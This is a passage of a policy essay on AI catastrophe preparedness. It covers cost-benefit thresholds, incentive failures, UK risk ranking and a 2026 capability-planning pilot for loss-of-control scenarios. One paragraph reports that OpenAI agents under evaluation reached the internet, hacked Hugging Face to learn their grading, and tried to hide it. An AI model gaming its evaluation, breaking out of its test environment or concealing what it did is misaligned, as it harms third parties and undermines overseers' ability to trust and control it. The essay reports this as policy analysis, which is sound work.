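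A low *r* is a weaker reason to reject cheap measures. Suppose the loss is again $10 trillion, and that for $200,000 a year a government could decide who is in charge, keep a list of contacts at the cloud companies, and hold an occasional exercise.

| Share of the loss averted (*r*) | Loss averted | Break-even probability at $20 million a year | Break-even probability at $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
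| 1% | $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.001% | $100 million | 20% | 0.2% |

An official who puts the risk at 0.1% a year should buy the cheap measures even if they would avert only 0.01% of the loss, but not if they would avert only 0.001%, as might happen if the plan existed only on paper. So an official who doubts that elaborate plans would help much can justify not having one, but would have to be far more pessimistic to justify not deciding in advance who would be in charge.

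Several commenters on Thornley's post questioned how far the mugging comparison applies. One said that the argument is usually about what society or the US government should do, and that people who point to a high p(doom) assume a government could reduce the risk substantially. Thornley agreed that this is a safe assumption for governments, though not for an individual choosing a career. Another commenter said that the worry fails when many actions, each with a tiny chance of helping, together change the risk substantially. Thornley doesn't think AI safety work is a mugging even for individuals, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

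These replies are about making a catastrophe less likely, so they help the official less than they might seem to. Someone who wants a contingency plan has to argue separately that the plan would work.

Rejecting a plan that costs more than it saves on average is also different from refusing to pay the stranger in Thornley's mugging. The stranger has a one in a "bajillion" chance of telling the truth, but the coin decides the fate of 10 bajillion people. The coin has an even chance of sending them to heaven anyway, so paying would save five people on average. Refusing is puzzling because the arithmetic favours paying, whereas the official has no such puzzle in turning down a $20 million plan that saves $1 million on average.

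Ordinary safety practice suggests that when the arithmetic favours a plan, an official shouldn't ignore it just because its chance of helping is very small. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, notes that fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still train for emergencies they will probably never face, and most people admire them for it. If the yearly chance of an AI failure is 0.1% and the plan has a one in a hundred chance of working, it would make a difference in about one year in 100,000. That is at least ten times the chance that engine failure causes a fatal crash on any single flight. The comparison is imperfect because airlines can learn which precautions work from millions of flights a year, while a government preparing for its first severe AI failure has no comparable record to learn from.

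Bram Cohen, a programmer, makes a more practical objection in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. If people paid everyone who claimed to be an alien in need of help, con artists would end up with all the money. Cohen would tell a supposed alien that paying an impostor now could leave nothing for a real alien later, and would ask for evidence. This gives an emergency planner a reason to compare the AI plan with other uses of the same money.

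### What else the money and attention could do

Many critics of AI doom think present harms deserve attention instead. *AI as Normal Technology* lists bias, job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance and damage to the free press among these harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think these problems matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, similarly describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, though none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate, and objects to the framing more than to the numbers. Ball's criticism is a reason to distrust extinction estimates from AI companies, but it has little bearing on a disaster well short of extinction.

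Talk about extinction doesn't seem to make the public forget present harms. According to the University of Zurich, a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people remained alert to present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a summary in which Hoes says that the 10,800 participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of catastrophe.

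But a ministry can't spend the same money twice, even though people can worry about two things at once. In the base case, the $20 million plan saves $100 million a year on average. If another project would save $10 for every dollar spent, the same $20 million would save $200 million, and an official with a fixed budget should choose that project. The AI plan would be the better choice only if the probability of failure were above 0.2% a year. The survey doesn't show whether such a project exists. An official who makes this comparison honestly and leaves the AI plan unfunded hasn't let the low probability crowd out planning. However, the comparison is much less likely to rule out a $200,000 measure than a $20 million one.

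### How much spending economists can justify

Some estimates of justified spending are very large even when the risk is modest. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023, since revised), Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit methods that US agencies use for road safety to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade.

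Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
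- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

The calculation ignores future generations and everyone outside the United States. Its weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it is the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

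AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the total. On the same valuation, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The money would go to prevention, through research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley also discuss refuges that would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, but they think the case for those depends mainly on how much people care about future generations.

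Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches even larger figures. In this model, AI poses a single risk of killing everyone at the end of a decade, and society chooses how much to spend beforehand to reduce it. The baseline makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1% if society spends nothing.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of it.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
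- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

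Those zeros fit the sceptics' argument. Let *ξ* be the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, *T* the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* the expected value of the lives lost to the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

In the baseline, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall below 1 if either the effect of the spending or the risk were five times smaller. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero once the risk falls below about a third of 1% per decade. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade, so the best amount to spend under their estimate is zero. The AI specialists' estimate comes to about 0.4% per decade, which justifies some spending.

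The official's 0.1% a year comes to about 1% per decade, the same figure as Jones's baseline, but Jones's 1% is the chance that everyone dies, while the official's is the chance of a far smaller disaster. Jones's model also leaves out low-cost measures that work unusually well. In the baseline, the first $20 million a year would remove only about 0.0002% of the extinction risk, whereas the official's plan supposedly averts 1% of the loss. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, shows that a small reduction in a catastrophic risk can be worth a great deal. But all three write mostly about prevention, so their results don't show how well the official's contingency plan would work.

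### Why some sceptics recommend preparing anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, yet *AI as Normal Technology* mainly recommends resilience, which they define as acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They reject weighing policies by the probability of catastrophe and prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions about AI proved wrong.

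Many of their proposals are what they call "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour wide access to AI models, including openly released ones, so that defenders can use them. They admit that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be cautious and ready to change course.

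So a low estimate doesn't have to displace preparation. But this is only one example, and the two writers, who think catastrophe unlikely, don't have to divide a ministry's budget. Much of their list is also groundwork for a response. An early warning system, for example, helps in an emergency only if someone has already decided who receives the warning and what that person may do about it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's latest work puts more emphasis on control. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop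 and test a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

This is a significant change. One of their earlier reasons for doubting catastrophic misalignment was that a system would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm, and they count this incident as support because the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. They now call for urgent investment in methods for controlling AI agents and in getting companies to adopt those methods. They also want action on cyberattacks, though they aren't certain that AI will favour attackers.

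People on both sides of the argument about catastrophe support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the US federal government has taken no concrete action on them, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They attribute this to the way government works. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, any of which can hold it up, whereas a president acting alone can impose restrictions on a few AI companies. If they are right, governments would be underprepared even if officials thought catastrophe was much more likely.

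## The view that incentives matter more than estimates

Suppose new evidence persuaded the official to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% a year. The expected benefit of a plan would be ten times larger. But the official's department would still have to pay for it, other people would still bear most of the loss, and nobody would thank the official for a plan that went unused. The official might therefore still not make one. On this view, people fail to prepare because they have too little to gain from preparing, whatever they believe about the probability.

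### Losses that fall on others

The break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*), is the right figure for a whole country, but a department or company may count only its own share of the loss. If that share is *s*, its break-even probability becomes *C*/(*rsL*).

In the base case, a $20 million plan averts $100 billion of a $10 trillion loss and breaks even if the annual probability of catastrophe is 0.02%. A department that would bear only 1% of the loss would save $1 billion, which raises its break-even probability to 2% a year. An official who cared only about the department's budget would therefore refuse the plan whether the estimate was 0.1% or 1%.

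The gap is wider for companies, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If a court held the company responsible for the full $10 trillion, its shareholders would lose only their $100 billion, because limited liability would protect everything else they own. Their expected loss is therefore at most $100 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

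| | Society | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the failure happens | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Yearly saving from halving the probability | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from a plan that averts 1% of the harm | $100 million | $0 |
| The same plan if the probability is 1% | $1 billion | $0 |

A contingency plan that averts 1% of the harm gains the shareholders nothing, because the remaining $9.9 trillion still bankrupts the company. The plan would have to avert more than 99% before it saved them anything. Limited liability therefore weakens a company's financial reason to prevent an enormous disaster, but almost eliminates its financial reason to plan for limiting the damage. Raising the probability estimate doesn't help, because it only multiplies a gain of zero. The problem disappears for smaller failures.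 If the harm were $50 billion, the shareholders would bear all of it and gain from any reduction.

Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes *judgment-proof*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of pollution and oil drilling that found strong evidence that such companies take less care. But Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expected this to matter less for AI than competition does. The largest technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, although several start-ups could not. But $20 billion is 0.2% of the $10 trillion loss in the base case. Even Alphabet and Microsoft, which Trout valued in the low trillions, could not pay that much.

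### Expecting the government to step in

A company may also expect the government to help after a disaster, such as with a bailout, a cheap loan, or an emergency response that the company doesn't pay for. As Trout explains, governments can't credibly promise to abandon the victims or let an essential industry collapse. Economists call the carelessness this expectation causes *charity hazard*. A company that expects the authorities to contain a failure has less reason to work out how to contain it itself.

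The expectation of a government rescue may be wrong. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little sign of government charity, though the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. A disaster could also provoke harsh regulation instead of a rescue. And charity hazard poorly explains why a national government itself lacks a plan, since it usually has nobody above it to rescue it.

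### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters. They combined county-level results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the previous three years, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national trends.

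Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness appeared to be an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra calculated its return as follows:

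- Spending 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
- That 1% cost $6.7 million and, with average damage of $47 billion a cycle, prevented about $49.4 million of it.
- Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle.
- Counting later cycles, with 4% annual interest and protection that wears out at 6% a year, each dollar saved about $15.

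This is an average, and the best unfunded project would probably have returned less. It is also weak evidence about contingency plans, because much of the preparedness money went on works such as flood defences. When Healy and Malhotra separated out spending meant to improve the response, such as training and emergency management, they found no clear effect on damage. However, the estimate was imprecise, and they measured damage to property and crops, which would not include any lives that a better response saved.

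It is less clear why voters ignored preparedness. They failed to reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay before a project brings benefits is probably not the main reason. They rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Like community relief, an AI contingency plan would benefit everyone a little without paying anyone directly.

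Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention, including preparedness, ahead of relief, and 20% would put relief first. They also asked people about hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

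The two findings are compatible if real voters seldom hear about preparedness. The survey told people exactly what each governor had done. Outside the survey, relief makes the news and a new emergency plan usually doesn't. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief, so some politicians may be responding to an incentive weaker than they think. Publicising a plan might win them some credit, although support for disaster prevention in general doesn't guarantee support for a plan about AI.

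### Short terms of office

Rare disasters give politicians a further reason to wait. If the chance of a severe AI failure is 0.1% a year, it is about 0.5% over a five-year term, so a minister who pays for a plan will almost certainly leave office before anyone needs it.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords reached a similar conclusion during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), found that the government had "a strong disincentive to invest against possible risks", especially unlikely ones with severe consequences. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the committee that a government has little reason to prepare for a disaster that probably won't happen during its term, and may fear that the public will call the preparation a waste. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, doubted that appointing a minister for resilience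 would help, because he thought such a minister would never be senior enough to make the Treasury fund something that wasn't happening at the expense of something that was.

The committee also blamed the Treasury's practice of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones. Discounting weakens the case for a flood barrier that takes years to pay for itself. It matters much less for the $20 million plan, whose costs and expected savings fall in the same year, unless most of the risk lies decades ahead.

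Much of the committee's evidence on this point was testimony from people with long experience of government but no way to measure how much each cause contributed. Short terms can't be the whole explanation. The committee noted that the same government spends readily on prevention in national security, where ministers serve equally short terms. It also criticised the official risk assessment for a bias against unlikely but severe risks, which is a fault in how officials handle probability and not only in their incentives.

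### Competition between companies

Competition sometimes makes products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that can charge more for a safer AI system because the businesses using it bear some of the costs when it goes wrong. Competition among those businesses generally increases the developer's investment in safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, which is where Trout argues the market fails. Customers notice when a chatbot regularly invents facts, but they can't easily tell which company is better prepared for a disaster that has never happened.

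A start-up that is losing money is also much more likely to go out of business by falling behind its rivals than by causing a catastrophe. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies in this position take even less care than limited liability alone would predict. As evidence that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout gives two examples, both about prevention: reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI.

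The price of a contingency plan probably isn't what deters these companies. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, and $20 million is less than half a percent of that. A promise to shut down a popular model in an emergency, while competitors keep theirs running, could cost far more. Each company's caution would also benefit its rivals, because one company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation. American nuclear operators faced the same problem and set up a body to inspect one another's plants, but only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

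### When a low estimate is convenient

Incentives may also influence the estimate itself. A manager who has no plan can either admit that other people would bear the loss or decide that the loss won't happen. The second is easier to live with and to defend to colleagues, and if it is wrong, most of the harm falls on other people. A low estimate reached this way would be an excuse for having no plan, not the reason for it. Better forecasts would do little good, because the manager would look for grounds to reject them.

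This view is plausible, but people in the AI industry don't reliably give low estimates, as Evan Hubinger's and Marcus Williams's figures show. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every risk, so the statement isn't a probability estimate, but it does show that Anthropic hasn't dismissed the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, which is unsurprising in a document written for investors.

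High estimates can be convenient too. Trout notes that leaders who think the race to build advanced AI will decide humanity's fate have more reason to try to win it.

An experiment could test whether officials' estimates are partly excuses. Researchers would give officials the same evidence about AI, tell a randomly chosen half that their own departments would have to fund any plan, and then ask everyone for a probability. If the officials who expected to pay gave lower estimates, the prospect of paying would be influencing their beliefs.

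### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions when only one thing changes.

| What changes | If people ignore small probabilities | If incentives matter most |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate rises from 0.1% to 1%, but the same people pay and bear the loss | Preparation increases if 1% is above their threshold | Preparation hardly changes |
| The decision-maker becomes responsible for more of the loss, but the estimate stays at 0.1% | Preparation hardly changes | Preparation increases |
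| People risk their own money and expect no help | Some still don't prepare | Nearly everyone prepares when it is worth the cost |

The second row has some support from outside AI. Trout cites a study of oil drilling in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes, even though the law hadn't made drilling any more dangerous. The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of incentives, because drillers can also learn about the risk from the price of insurance.

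The earlier comparison between a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion works only for people whose own losses grow with the size of the disaster. The $100 billion company would buy a $20 million plan to avert 1% of the smaller loss, since that would save its shareholders $100 million a year on average. It would refuse a plan at the same price to avert 1% of the larger loss, because the remaining loss would still bankrupt it. The company would seem to be neglecting a small probability when it was only following its shareholders' interests. Politicians might do the same, because they can lose office only once.

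Case histories have a similar weakness, because we can learn from BP before the *Deepwater Horizon* spill or TEPCO before the Fukushima nuclear accident only if we know what managers believed as well as what they stood to lose. The incentive explanation would fit better if an AI company planned carefully for political threats to its business but not for disasters that would mainly hurt others.

### People who leave their own property unprotected

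Many homeowners don't insure against floods that could destroy their houses. Incentives may explain some of this, since an owner with little equity has less to lose, and others may count on disaster aid. But these incentives can't explain the zero bids in the poker-chip experiment, where the students were risking their own money and nobody would cover their losses.

Some people neglect small risks even when they would bear the whole loss. Trout reports that research has found similar biases among company managers, although older companies in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle rare risks better. The AI industry is young, so biases and incentives could both lead it to neglect such risks.

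Making a company liable for more of the harm won't influence a manager who treats a 0.1% chance as zero. Compulsory insurance might, because it replaces an unlikely loss with an annual premium, which the insurer can lower for companies that prepare. But insurers can cover only a small part of the losses from a severe AI failure. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

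## The view that planning should not depend on likelihood

Even if the official reads 0.1% correctly, trusts the figure and would gain from having a plan, the government may not make one. Governments generally score each risk for likelihood and impact, then prepare for those that score highest, which can exclude an unlikely disaster however bad it would be. Critics of this approach would leave likelihood out, at least under **deep uncertainty**, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

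### How the UK ranks its risks

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department writes a **reasonable worst-case scenario**, the worst version it considers plausible after excluding the least likely extremes. The department estimates the chance that this scenario will occur within a fixed number of years and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Officials plot the scores on a grid called a risk matrix.

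Officials use the matrix to help decide which risks get their own plans, according to a method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Risks that are both likely and severe usually get one. For severe but less likely risks, officials decide case by case. For the rest, they rely on general plans for consequences that many emergencies share.

The document also sets a minimum likelihood for accidents and natural hazards, which generally had to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the assessment. An attack could enter without meeting that minimum if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

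The document is undated, but its two-year window matches the 2019 assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows that several rules have changed since then.

| Rule | 2019 assessment | 2026 register |
|---|---|---|
| Window for accidents and natural hazards | 2 years | 5 years |
| Window for attacks | 2 years | 2 years |
| Likelihood scores, 1 to 5 | Each point is ten times as likely as the last | Under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, over 25% |
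| Impact score | Average across several kinds of harm | Driven by the most severe kinds of harm |
| Likelihood floor | 1 in 100,000 a year, except for attacks | None stated |

Mengesha and colleagues criticise the use of a two-year horizon for all risks, but this criticism is out of date because the window for accidents and hazards has been longer since the 2022 assessment. They also treat the floor as still in force. That may be right, but the 2026 guide doesn't mention a floor, and its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit.

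### How a ranking can neglect a risk that nobody is ignoring

The two risks compared earlier, a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion and a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 billion, have equal expected losses. Over five years, their chances of occurring are about 0.5% and 41%, which score 2 and 5 for likelihood on the 2026 scale.

The impact scores may not make up the difference, because they stop at 5. On the scale that Hilton described in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a 2021 submission to a House of Lords committee, any loss above £10 billion or any event that killed more than 1,000 people got the top score. Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. If the top score still starts anywhere near £10 billion, both of our losses get a 5, and the more likely one ranks well ahead even when every official multiplies correctly.

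A fixed floor has a similar fault because, like the psychological threshold described earlier, it stays the same however large the loss is. At a floor of 1 in 100,000 a year (0.001%), a plan that averted a $100 billion loss would save an expected $1 million a year. If the $200,000 package of cheap measures averted a loss that large, it would be worth five times its cost at the floor and still worth buying for some risks below it. Hilton's example is a supervolcano that halts food production worldwide, which a government could prepare for cheaply by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that can turn wood into food.

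But the requirement for evidence probably does more than the floor to keep AI out of the matrix. The official's 0.1% is a hundred times the floor, and even the 2022 superforecasters' figure for extinction, about 0.005% a year, is five times the floor. The document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists "not enough evidence to be able to assess it" as a reason to exclude a risk, and an AI system that escapes control has no human attacker whose intentions the intelligence services could assess instead. The UK currently classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term pressure outside the matrix, and keeps loss-of-control scenarios in a separate departmental register, as the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026).

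Choosing a reasonable worst case can also leave most of the expected loss out of planning. If AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion failure and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion one, the expected losses are $1 billion and $10 billion a year. A department that sets the larger failure aside as an unlikely extreme leaves out about 91% of the total.

Hilton also found signs that departments choose these scenarios partly by what the government could cope with. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told MPs in 2011 that a bird flu with a 60% death rate was "almost unpreparable for", so planners used the 1918 influenza instead. It makes sense not to spend money on a plan that wouldn't help, but the danger should still be recorded at its full size, because officials also use these scenarios to compare risks. A reader of the matrix can't tell which scenarios were scaled down to be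 manageable.

The length of the window matters most for risks that are growing. The four AI models cited earlier forecast a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. These score 2 and 4 on the 2026 likelihood scale. A longer window raises the scores of other risks too, but the probability of a steady risk would rise only about sixfold between those dates, while this forecast rises nearly thirteenfold. Assessors do know more about the near future, which is the official defence of short windows, but that doesn't help with a risk whose response takes longer than the window to build.

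### How strong the evidence of bias is

The House of Lords committee that criticised the assessment's bias against unlikely but severe risks had read a classified version and heard from 85 witnesses. It found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and warned that the assessment's matrix might create false confidence. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that ministers shouldn't judge how much attention a risk deserves by its place on the matrix.

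This is good evidence that the method can mislead, but the committee didn't measure how many plans the method had displaced. The system doesn't always neglect unlikely disasters. The 2026 guide lists a national power outage among six risks that deserve particular preparation, although it calls a total failure of the network "highly unlikely".

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* also defends the list as a representative sample, rather than a complete one, from which planners work out the consequences that many disasters share. Generators and emergency water supplies would be useful whether a storm or an AI system had cut off the electricity. They wouldn't help anyone find copies of a model on rented computers or order a cloud company to delete them, so planning for shared consequences would meet only part of what an AI emergency requires.

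The critics who examined the system most closely didn't recommend discarding likelihood. The Lords committee wanted a second matrix comparing impact with vulnerability, several scenarios for any risk where the scenarios would differ, and a 15-year assessment for unlikely risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which followed a review for the government, recommends planning around impact and preparedness "with less focus on likelihood". The government has moved some way towards these critics. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the government is reviewing the method again, including the use of multiple scenarios, and plans changes from 2027.

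### Planning around capabilities

Planners who use robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, start with the available measures and look for those that work acceptably in many different futures. They also agree in advance on warning signs that would make them revise the plan. Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan for similar flexibility, because its designers allowed for different rates of sea-level rise instead of assuming a single rate.

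Suppose a severe AI failure could take three forms. A specialised plan would avert $100 billion of losses in the first form and nothing in the other two, while a general plan would avert $60 billion in all three. The specialised plan is better on average only if the first form accounts for more than 60% of the risk. Experts whose estimates of that share range from 20% to 70% would disagree about which plan is better on average, but they could still agree that the general plan helps in every case. A planner who values robustness would choose the general plan for that reason.

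In **capability-based planning**, a government works out what it must be able to do in an emergency, then checks whether it can. The US government derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios in the 2000s. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged its findings. But the assessment still measures capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it may not test readiness for an emergency those scenarios leave out.

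### The 2026 pilot for AI

Mengesha and colleagues combined the two methods in August 2026. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, they chose three yes-or-no features for each class and looked for a scenario matching each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun improving itself. When several scenarios fit a combination, they chose the most severe. The resulting library has 28 or 29 scenarios, as the paper gives both numbers.

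They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", meaning cutting off a system already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

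| Decision rule | What a capability must do to pass in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

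None of the rules uses a probability, and most produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively conclude that a government could start on these measures before agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk to accept.

The exception matters more than they suggest. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system passed in 32%, the highest score. Coordination often helps, but containment is more often decisive, and a government that has the resources for only one still has to choose between them.

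Raters estimated the gap between what each crisis scenario required and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more.

Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a response really needs all 12, and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the response has a 28% chance of working. Raising that to 50% would require each capability to have about a 94% chance. This weakens the earlier case for cheap measures, because deciding who is in charge, for example, may prevent almost no harm if that person can't cut off the system's computing power.

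These numbers are all tentative because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. One person rating every capability for 28 scenarios would have to produce 1,820 sets of ratings. No government has yet handled a severe AI failure, so judgements about what would work are informed guesses. The pilot also covers only what a response would require. It assumes a generally competent government and doesn't assess whether any real one has these capabilities or when to invest in them.

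### A rule for when probabilities are unknown

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a narrower exception to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His *anti-catastrophe principle*, set out in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, applies when regulators face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. Under the principle, they should compare the worst result of each option and try to eliminate the worst of these results, while still considering what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

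In the base case, the worst result is a loss of $10 trillion without a plan and about $9.9 trillion with the $20 million plan, so comparing worst results favours the plan. It would still favour the plan if the chance of failure were known to be one in a billion a year, when the plan would save an expected $100. The principle should therefore apply only when probabilities are unknown. An official who sincerely estimates 0.1% doesn't meet that condition and should use the break-even formula. The principle is more useful to a government whose advisers refuse to give a figure or can't narrow their disagreement.

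Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the stronger claim, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although nobody knows its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. Their argument concerns the regulation of AI development, so even if courts accepted it, governments would still need another basis for choosing contingency plans.

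### Whether planners can do without probabilities

Choosing which scenarios to include amounts to weighting them. In a library of 28 scenarios, a capability that helps only in the eight involving loss of control scores 29%. Adding eight cyberattack scenarios lowers its score to 22%, although the danger has not changed. The American list had the same problem, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

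Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving scenarios unweighted "is a stance and not neutrality". They reply that declaring the set of features at least makes the choice visible, so critics can propose others. They also compared their library with five possible worlds that the UK government had described for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but only 14% fitted the one with slow AI progress. Someone who expects slow progress would therefore have reason to doubt the resulting priorities. The team repeated its rankings within each class of threat, which is a partial check. A better check would be for a second team to build its own library and see whether the same capabilities ranked highest.

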